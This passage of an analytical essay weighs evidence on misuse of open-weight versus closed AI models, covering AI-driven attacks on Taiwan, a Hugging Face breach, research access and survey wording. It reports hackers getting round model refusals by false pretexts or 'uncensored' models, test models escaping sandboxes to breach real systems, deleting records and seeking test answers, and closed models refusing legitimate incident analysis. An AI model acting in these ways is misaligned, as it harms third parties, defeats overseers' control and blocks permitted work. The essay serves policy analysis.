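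The open-source parts were Hermes and OpenClaw, two programs that give a model tools and instructions and coordinate several agents. Either can work with a closed or open-weight model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* misdescribed the eight agents as "eight open-source AI models". The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT more carefully notes that Dream recovered the structure around the model, but that the model remains unknown.

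Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, but Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Security researcher Cris Thomas, quoted in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), stressed that a capable person still had to choose the targets and set the goal. These accounts are compatible if people planned the attack and the agents then ran much of it.

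The ministry confirmed that hackers using AI agents attacked government agencies in July, but the damage figures come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. The case is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can help people break into government systems, but it is not yet evidence about open-weight models.

### Misuse of DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a clearer case on 30 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes and was sending it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In one session in May, DeepSeek picked out known security flaws, downloaded attack code that others had published, searched for vulnerable machines and tried to break into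 them.

These automated attacks all failed because the targets' settings happened to block them. Working manually, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) combines the manual and automated attacks, which makes DeepSeek appear responsible for the thefts.

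The hacker also reached DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek had much the same opportunity to notice and stop the abuse as Anthropic had with Claude. The attack could have happened the same way if DeepSeek had never published any weights. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it had the weakest controls. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its own safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. If Unit 42 is right about the motive, this suggests that a closed provider's safeguards can drive a hacker to another service.

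The security firm TeamT5 reached a similar conclusion about Chinese state-linked groups. According to CybersecAsia, the firm found that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models. It also found that hackers still wanted Western models but had to work harder to bypass their safeguards, and that Kimi K3 cost too much to use widely. The increase is weak evidence that open models caused it, because the groups could have had other reasons to attack more often and researchers could not connect every intrusion with a particular AI system. One of the groups TeamT5 named had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after posing as security engineers.

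Hackers also combine models. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a June 2026 campaign aimed at Taiwan that used DeepSeek V4-Pro only for attack reasoning and writing scripts. The hacker in Unit 42's case had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, and had tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. It would be hard to classify either operation as simply "open" or "closed".

The closest case to a documented theft with an altered model appears in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of records that hackers had left on their machines. A Spanish-speaking hacker asked a model to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. When it refused, the hacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which cooperated. In at least one case, the resulting AI agent copied an app's database, which held details of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets,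 and prepared a withdrawal. Talos did not name the uncensored model, but such models are usually altered versions of open-weight ones.

Yet Talos also found that most hackers did not need an altered model. Many got ordinary models to help by claiming to own the system they were attacking, or by saying the work was for a hacking competition. Some models objected, in one case only after producing a working attack tool. Together with Unit 42's findings, this suggests that safeguards slow some hackers down and send others elsewhere, but are often easy to get around.

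Criminals have shown interest in running open-weight models themselves. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. These posts are evidence of intentions, but only weak evidence of harm. One analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy specialised AI tools or stolen API keys could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2. Another cautioned that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen so far were not very good.

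### Counting altered models

People have published thousands of open-weight models with their refusals weakened or removed. They often label these models "uncensored" or, if the refusals were suppressed by editing the weights, "abliterated". Researchers can count the models with these labels on sites such as Hugging Face, but the total is a poor measure of danger. It can include the same altered model many times in different file formats, and it misses unlabeled models and copies that people keep on their own computers.

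A large total of altered models could also consist mostly of small ones with little dangerous knowledge. Many people want fewer refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own security. Download figures would help show which altered models people use, but not what they use them for.

### Unintended actions in Anthropic's tests

Closed models have also caused harm when nobody meant to misuse them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests, and it later reported a fourth. The tests were meant to run in a simulation, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

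In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it recognised that the accounts were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January when it could not abandon its task.

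Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had misread plentiful evidence that they were not, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued its own goals or tried to hide its actions. It has given METR wide access to the transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

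Whether the weights were private or public made no difference to these incidents. An open-weight model could behave in the same way if someone gave it the same task and the same faulty test. OpenAI had a comparable failure when its models escaped from a test, which began the Hugging Face breach. Developers of closed models run a great many such tests, keep the transcripts and have disclosed some of the failures, so these cases don't show that closed models are more reckless.

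Even with those records, Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and discovered it in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million most suspicious ones more closely, and found no further cases as serious. Nobody can run a search like that across all the private computers where people use open-weight models.

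### Why the recorded cases cannot rank the two kinds

For a case of misuse to reach the public, four things usually have to happen:

1. Someone keeps a record of what the user asked the model to do.
2. A filter or an investigator recognises the activity as abuse.
3. The investigator works out who was responsible or what harm followed.
4. The organisation that found the abuse decides to publish it.

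A closed provider can do the first two by itself, because every request passes through its computers. The third is harder, as the OpenAI dating scam case shows. The process can also miss people who use someone else's account. One ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks using an API key stolen from a victim, so the activity would at first have looked like that customer's own.

When someone runs a downloaded model privately, the only record is on their own computer, where investigators usually can't see it. The victim may notice a break-in, but the traces on its network may not show which model wrote the attack code, or whether a model was involved at all. Investigators then depend on luck, as in the Unit 42 case, where the hacker's AI agent accidentally made the hacker's whole workspace public. Even then, the hacker had already deleted some files, and the logs from one of the AI tools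 were missing.

A company that hosts open-weight models could publish threat reports, as Anthropic does. But a lack of reports from a provider is not evidence that its customers behave well, and a provider that publishes many cases may just be looking harder.

Suppose that people misuse closed models 200 times in a year and open-weight models 600 times. These numbers are invented.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
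|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 200 | 600 |
| Share that becomes public | 50% | 5% |
| Published cases | 100 | 30 |

In this example, open-weight models were misused more often, but the published cases alone would suggest that closed models were misused more than three times as often. If 20% of open-weight misuse became public, however, the same 30 published cases would represent only 150 actual ones, and closed models would really be misused more. With these figures, that is true whenever the share is above 15%. No one knows the true share for open-weight models, so the published counts are consistent with either conclusion.

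Even the actual totals would not show which kind of model is riskier. Closed models might have more cases because they have more users, or fewer cases with worse consequences. The totals also would not measure marginal risk, since some people would manage without the model, as the operators whom ChatGPT refused to help apparently did.

### What better records would need

Police casework could avoid some of these problems. If investigators examined the devices in a random sample of fraud or hacking cases, they could record which model each suspect had used, whether it ran locally and whether anyone had altered it. The sample would still leave out criminals who were never caught, but it would not depend on which AI companies choose to publish. No police force appears to release such figures.

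Talos's study shows that similar work is possible with traces left on hackers' machines. But its non-random sample draws heavily on logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so it probably overrepresents closed models and careless hackers.

No public database appears to record release type consistently enough to compare open-weight and closed models. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies its entry *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks* (2025) by type of harm, severity, business function and the task the AI performed, but not by whether the model was open-weight or closed. The AI Incident Database's *Hermes Agent* page lists the Taiwan attack under the name of the agent program, which could have been running either kind of model. Incident databases could add a field for how the developer had released the model.

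That field would not be enough without a second one for where the model ran, as several of the cases above show.

| Case | Were the model's weights public? | Where did the model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of September 2025 | No | Anthropic's service |
| Hacker reported by Unit 42 | Yes | DeepSeek's own service |
| Chinese influence operations described to ChatGPT | Apparently, for the Chinese models | The operators' computers |
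| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Theft from a Telegram app | Probably | Unknown |

Only the third case clearly involves the private use that worries critics of open weights, and OpenAI's account of it rests on one user's reports. A database would also need an "unknown" option, because without one an editor would probably have filed the Taiwan attack under open-weight models.

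## What researchers and defenders have done with open weights

People also use downloaded models to study how AI goes wrong and to protect computer systems, and supporters of open release expect this work to make AI safer. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". For scrutiny to make a model safer, outsiders must examine it and find its flaws, somebody must fix them, and the fix must reach the copies people have already downloaded. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

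### From finding a flaw to fixing every copy

Outsiders quickly examine the best-known open-weight models. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the release, and by October 2026 two governments, a rival developer and a security firm had tested GLM-5.3. But few models get this much attention. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models. Many of those users presumably come to build something rather than to look for faults.

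Researchers who test open-weight models for flaws usually find some. Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco (2025) ran automated attacks on eight of these models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, using both single prompts and longer conversations, and found weaknesses in all of them. Cisco sells security products and so benefits from such results, but other testers have found similar weaknesses. However, the attacks only required sending prompts, which also works on closed models, so the study is weak evidence that publishing weights helps people find flaws.

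There is less evidence that anyone then fixes the flaws. Z.ai worked on GLM-5.3's safeguards with vetted security partners before publishing the weights, but the developer of a closed model could have done the same before release. Anthropic's researchers still got past the published model's safeguards most of the time. Users can also make repairs themselves. Nvidia has published its own improved version of GLM-5.2, and Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reports. Both releases show benefits of openness, though using them is optional.

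The last step has the least evidence, because a site can count downloads of a corrected version but not the old copies still running. By contrast, OpenAI could reverse its faulty GPT-4o update for everyone once outside evaluations had exposed the problem. All four steps worked there without anyone outside OpenAI needing the weights.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether users install updates. An open-weight model and a closed one each have 100 serious flaws. Outsiders can study the open-weight model's weights, so they find 80 of its flaws, and its developer fixes 60. They find only 50 in the closed model, and its developer fixes 40. If half of the open-weight model's users install the new version, an average of 30 flaws per user are removed, compared with 40 for the closed model, whose fixes reach everyone. The open-weight model's average is higher only if more than two-thirds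 of its users update. That many might well update to fix flaws that endanger them, such as agent hijacking, but not to fix weak refusals.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This is evidence against the claim that scrutiny has already made open-weight models safer than closed ones. Scrutiny may still have made them safer than they would otherwise have been, because the models come from different developers and the open-weight ones might have been even worse if nobody had examined them.

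### Research that needed the weights

Some research depends on having a model's weights, which let researchers examine the calculations that lead to an answer, change them and see what happens. With prompts alone, they can observe only what the model does. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

Researchers can study "emergent misalignment" without access to a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time. The researchers saw a similar effect in an open-weight Qwen model.

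The effect was harder to explain without access to a model's internals. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They compared its internal activity during good and bad answers and extracted a pattern associated with the bad ones. Removing this pattern from versions of the model that had learned to misbehave from different data largely stopped their misbehaviour too. OpenAI's researchers separately found internal patterns in GPT-4o that controlled the same kind of misbehaviour, so the explanation seems to apply to at least one closed model, though only OpenAI had the access needed to check.

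Dombrowski and colleagues also needed weights to find that the dangerous ability that safeguards hide increases with model size. Outsiders can't check whether the same is true of closed models, because they can't remove the safeguards.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment on filtering training data required training new models with and without the dangerous biology texts, so published weights would not have been enough. It is also unclear how far its result generalizes. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for removing narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They add that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why the method worked in one model and failed in gpt-oss. To find out, researchers would need the developers' training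 data records more than they need the weights.

### What outsiders learn about closed models

Outsiders find serious faults in closed models too, such as FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair those faults, but they may not do so.

Closed developers can also give selected outsiders information that nobody could get from the weights. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. According to OpenAI (2026), the two will publish their findings and the terms of their work. Someone who had downloaded the models could have run new experiments on them, but would not have had the records of what the models did during the attack.

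The weakness of such arrangements is that the developer chooses who takes part and can set the terms, as OpenAI did for METR's review of gpt-oss. Researchers who download an open-weight model don't need the developer's permission, so they are freer to publish findings that embarrass it. Government testing depends less on the developer's goodwill, though governments don't always publish the results promptly.

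### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model followed an accident at a closed developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the test's answers.

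The models carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A Hugging Face employee noted that whenever the models tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. This supports OpenAI's view that the models were trying to pass the test, not cause damage. They still obtained some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts.

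| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach, without knowing who or what was behind it |
| 20 | OpenAI realises that its own models were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical account |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date on which OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI had already noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, but it learned that this was the same incident only when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials.

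According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later revealed that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

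Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used agents running on the model to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent no stolen credentials or attack data outside the company.

In its first account of the intrusion, Hugging Face credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts. It doesn't name the model behind that system, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. Some reports overstate GLM-5.2's role. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) says that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model.

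### Delangue's conclusion and Papadatos's reply

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders everywhere need open models. "We couldn't have done it with an API", he said in an interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He argued that danger arises when attackers have powerful systems and defenders have weak ones, so wider access makes the world safer. He also pointed out that the models responsible had never been released in the form that did the damage, and took this as proof that keeping AI "behind closed doors" doesn't work. According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), he repeated his case at the UN Security Council in September, in a session where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke.

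Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's claims for defence overstated. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. His point was that most defenders are in a much worse position to use a model like GLM-5.2 than Hugging Face was, though he did not deny that it helped Hugging Face.

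Hugging Face employs AI specialists and had the servers to run a very large model at short notice. A hospital could also download GLM-5.2, but it would need someone to set it up, and it would still have to repair its old equipment after using the model to understand the attack. Hugging Face advised choosing and checking a model before an emergency, which is sensible for large organisations, but small ones would find it hard to do.

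The case does show that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate work at a critical moment, and that an open-weight model can do that work. GLM-5.2's success was probably not just luck. Axios reported in June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He said this on social media while arguing against limits on American models, so it is weak evidence.

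It is less clear that Hugging Face needed open weights rather than a closed model that would not refuse. The refusals resulted partly from government policy. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made limits on hacking help a condition of releasing the American models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, a closed model might have analysed the log. But the company would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside provider, so keeping the data in-house is harder without open weights.

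The breach doesn't support Delangue's larger conclusion that withholding models doesn't work. OpenAI's mistake was to test dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. Publishing their weights would not have corrected that mistake, and would have let anyone run them with their safeguards removed. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards because it still had the only authorised copies. Hugging Face, where Delangue is chief executive, read the breach more carefully than he did, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

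One success also can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. GLM-5.2 can attack simulated company networks as well as analyse intrusions, and nobody has counted how often people use it for each purpose.

Most who drew lessons from the case had something to gain. Delangue's argument suits Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, as Stan (2026) observes in *Hugging Face CEO*. Days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to build open security tools, which Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. SaferAI opposed publishing models with dangerous abilities before the case. None of this changes what happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse its log, which is the most useful part of the evidence.

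### What developers disclose

Publishing a model's weights is a form of disclosure, but it leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the model's safety, including the training data, the developer's risk assessment, the results of failed tests and the reasons for going ahead with the release. Developers of open-weight models don't reliably publish this information separately.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. The December 2025 edition gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about topics such as their data, computing, risk testing and customers' use of their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the criteria had also changed. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95. Midjourney,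 whose models are closed, and xAI, whose leading model was closed, tied for last with scores of 14.

Open developers disclosed more at those extremes, but across the whole ranking, whether a company publishes weights is a poor guide to how open it is about everything else. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers at the time, all scored below the average, and below Anthropic and Google. Companies of both kinds revealed least about their training data, their computing and the effects of their models after release. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe.

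Safety disclosures are even less complete, since few open-weight developers have published worst-case tests of their models. The most detailed such study came from OpenAI, which mainly develops closed models.

When GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai gave the public no safety framework to go with it, and TechCrunch got no reply when it asked the company about the model, according to The Next Web. Two months later, Z.ai was more forthcoming about GLM-5.3's hacking ability and why the company was delaying the release of the model's weights.

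Developers of closed models also choose what to reveal. After the July breach, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points on 28 July and promised a fuller report. Delangue wants the law to require companies to disclose attacks by their AI agents, along with records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such a rule would improve scrutiny of both open-weight and closed models, and it would give people information they can't get from the weights.

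Government review could also make up for some of what developers leave out. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it has not covered open-weight models so far.

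## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Surveys can record whether people believe open-weight models are less safe, but they can't establish whether the models are. Campaigners use the results to claim public support, yet those results can change a great deal with the wording. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey findings about AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. Researchers call it a framing effect when a change of wording alters people's answers without altering their beliefs.

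### The AI Policy Institute's polls on open models

The most direct public poll on the subject seems to be one YouGov ran in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank. Of 1,118 voters, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. The institute accurately called this a 2:1 margin, but 30% of voters took neither side and opponents were not a majority.

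The announcement summarises the question, and a separate document gives its exact wording and answer options, so people who read only the announcement can't tell whether voters saw an argument first. The announcement does explain that the institute simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because it thought most people would not know what a model's weights were. The word "powerful" also matters, because someone who opposes publishing the most powerful models may have no objection to small ones.

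The AI Policy Institute wants stricter regulation of AI. It says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a second announcement from the same poll. That announcement reports that 65% of voters put keeping AI away from bad actors first, and 22% put providing its benefits to everyone first. The institute has published many of its questions in full, so outsiders can check them for the effects described below.

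The institute's later polls add little about open weights. TIME reported that a June 2024 poll suggested voters may be sceptical of "open-source" AI, but gave no figure. The institute's June 2026 poll, a month before the dispute over Kimi K3, had 35 questions, but none was about open models.

No published poll appears to ask the opposite question, such as whether a few companies should have sole control of the most powerful models. The closest is a question the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) asked within a week of the institute's poll. The Accelerator told half of its 1,006 respondents that some policymakers feared big AI companies would put profit before helping society, then asked about a publicly run technology hub for AI research. The hub had 76% support. People could support such a hub and oppose publishing powerful models without contradicting themselves, but a supporter of open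 weights could cite this poll as easily as an opponent could cite the institute's.

### The tendency to agree

An agree-disagree item asks how far the respondent agrees with a single statement. Some people agree with almost anything, perhaps from politeness or because thinking of objections takes effort. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% did. A survey that used only one of these statements would have reported majority support for it, whichever one it was.

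AI surveys show signs of the same habit. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of American adults in which 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements. Some may have had a consistent reason, such as expecting people to use controllable AI to destroy one another, but others were probably agreeing out of habit.

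The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In the same poll, only 21% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the other choice was mandatory guardrails. A voter could accept the first proposal and reject the second, because the ban would cover more systems. Even so, the 82% is a poor guide to how many people want a ban.

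Asking whether people "support" a statement, rather than whether they agree with it, still presents only one side. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a regularly updated list, records a 2023 poll in which 59% agreed with a statement about making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and 58% supported it. A better question would name both open-weight and closed models and ask which are safer.

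### Forbidding and not allowing

Logically equivalent questions can get different answers. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 46% of Americans thought their country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% thought it should not allow them. Later researchers repeated the experiment and found a gap too, though its size varied. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people without strong feelings may say no both to forbidding something and to allowing it.

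A poll would therefore probably find less support for restrictions if it asked whether the government should forbid companies from publishing powerful models than if it asked whether the government should allow them to. Nobody seems to have tested this pair of questions. But the distinction already affects how people report AI polls. The AI Policy Institute writes in its 2026 report that 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres over having them without AI rules. Those voters picked an option headed "Do not allow data centers". Fewer might have picked it if the heading had been "Ban data centers".

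### The choices on offer

The AI Policy Institute also found that support for a measure can depend on what people compare it with. The January 2025 figures below come from its *AIPI Toplines* (2025).

| Measure | Support when the alternative was no AI rules | Support when the alternative was safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on building more advanced AI, January 2025 | 48% | 20% |
| Temporary ban on building more advanced AI, June 2026 | 63% | 21% |
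| No new local data centres, June 2026 | 57% | 38% |

Someone could quote either column accurately, but the two would leave very different impressions. The institute interprets the 63% mainly as opposition to having no rules.

This effect has already affected one report about open models. In July 2024 the institute asked about priorities for a second Trump administration, and voters put keeping Americans safe from AI 15 points ahead of beating China. It then asked them to choose between tightly secured models, meant to keep China from catching up, and less secure ones that might do more for free speech. Voters preferred the secure models by 43 points. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, took this as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI. This inference is weak because the question presented the free-speech models as less secure, which supporters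 of open weights dispute.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can also make people appear to hold opinions they don't. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. If the survey had offered only yes and no, and the unsure group had split evenly, about 38% would have said yes, roughly double the share who actually did.

The middle options in a question can also affect the answer. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question and found that 48% expected more good and 19% expected equal amounts. Its question offered more options between the extremes, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers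 that can think for themselves", which may have alarmed people. A question about open weights needs both "no difference" and "don't know", so that people who think the models are equally safe aren't counted with people who have no opinion.

### Arguments and earlier questions

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in developing some AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause, and 69% supported one. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. The balanced wording probably explains at least part of the difference. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, and this may also have lowered support. One of YouGov's other versions included an opposing argument and still got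 60% support.

Giving people arguments for both sides sometimes changes their answers very little. In January 2025, 68% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies and 9% opposed them. The next question summarised the case for and against, and 64% were in favour and 15% against. But the same people answered both questions, and some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent.

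In a classic 1948 study of question order, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley found that 37% of Americans would let Communist reporters into the United States if that question came first, but 73% would if they had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Most people wanted access for American reporters and then felt obliged to be fair. Similarly, someone who has just said in a survey that American companies should be free to publish their model weights may find it awkward to deny Chinese companies the same freedom.

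The order of questions may also affect answers to broad questions about AI. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute opened its poll by asking whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, and 50% were more concerned. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked the question after a series of items that mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and 56% were more concerned. Those items may have contributed to the increase, but so may 17 months of news, a change from general respondents to likely voters, and the addition of the words "about the risks" to the question.

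### Two questions in one

In its 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, and 84% did. Voters who took the risk seriously but didn't want Congress involved had no accurate answer to give, nor did those who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it.

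Pollsters can't easily measure how much this matters unless they also ask about each part separately, but another of the institute's questions offers a rough comparison. In January 2025, 52% said keeping powerful AI models from America's enemies was a higher priority than giving developers freedom to innovate. In June 2026, the first option also included "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and 71% chose it. The added aim may explain some of this 19-point increase. But support for a temporary ban over no regulation rose 15 points between the same two polls with hardly any change in wording, so most of the increase could have other causes.

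Asking people whether they agree that "open models are dangerous and governments should restrict them" would be the same mistake, because many might accept the first half and reject the second.

### Words that respondents interpret differently

One word can change what people think a question is about. Anthis and colleagues asked one sample whether robots and AIs deserve respect, and 55.7% agreed. When they asked another sample about "sentient" robots and AIs, 71.1% agreed. But adding "sentient" raised support for campaigns against exploiting robots and AIs by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that a word will have the same effect in every question.

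Survey respondents may misunderstand "open source" because many have met the term elsewhere. A programmer may think of Linux, while someone else may imagine a model that anybody can edit for everyone, like Wikipedia. TIME explained open-source AI as releasing a model's "source code", but whether the developer publishes the weights matters most for misuse. A short description that people can understand without knowing either term would be clearer. Anthis and colleagues defined their main terms at the start of the survey and again on each page where they appeared.

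Researchers could find misunderstandings early by asking a few people to explain a draft question in their own words. This seems uncommon in AI surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

Wording affects experts' answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts that asked AI researchers about human-level performance in two ways. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents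 think of everything a job involves besides its separate tasks. Quoting only one of the dates would make expert opinion look much more settled than it was.

### One hundred people, three headlines

An invented example shows how a survey about open weights could mislead even if everyone answered honestly and understood every word. Suppose that 100 people hold the following views:

| View of open-weight models | People |
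|---|---|
| They add misuse risk but do more good for safety overall | 40 |
| They add risk, and governments should restrict their release | 25 |
| They are no different in safety from closed models | 20 |
| They are safer in every way | 15 |

Three pollsters could each put a different question to the same 100 people. One asks whether open models carry added risk, and 65 agree. Another asks whether openness makes AI safer overall, and 55 agree. The third asks whether governments should restrict the release of open models, and only 25 agree. The headlines could be "Two-thirds say open AI is riskier", "Most say openness makes AI safer" and "Three in four don't back limits on open AI". All three would be true, because the 40 people in the first row agree with the first two statements but not the third.

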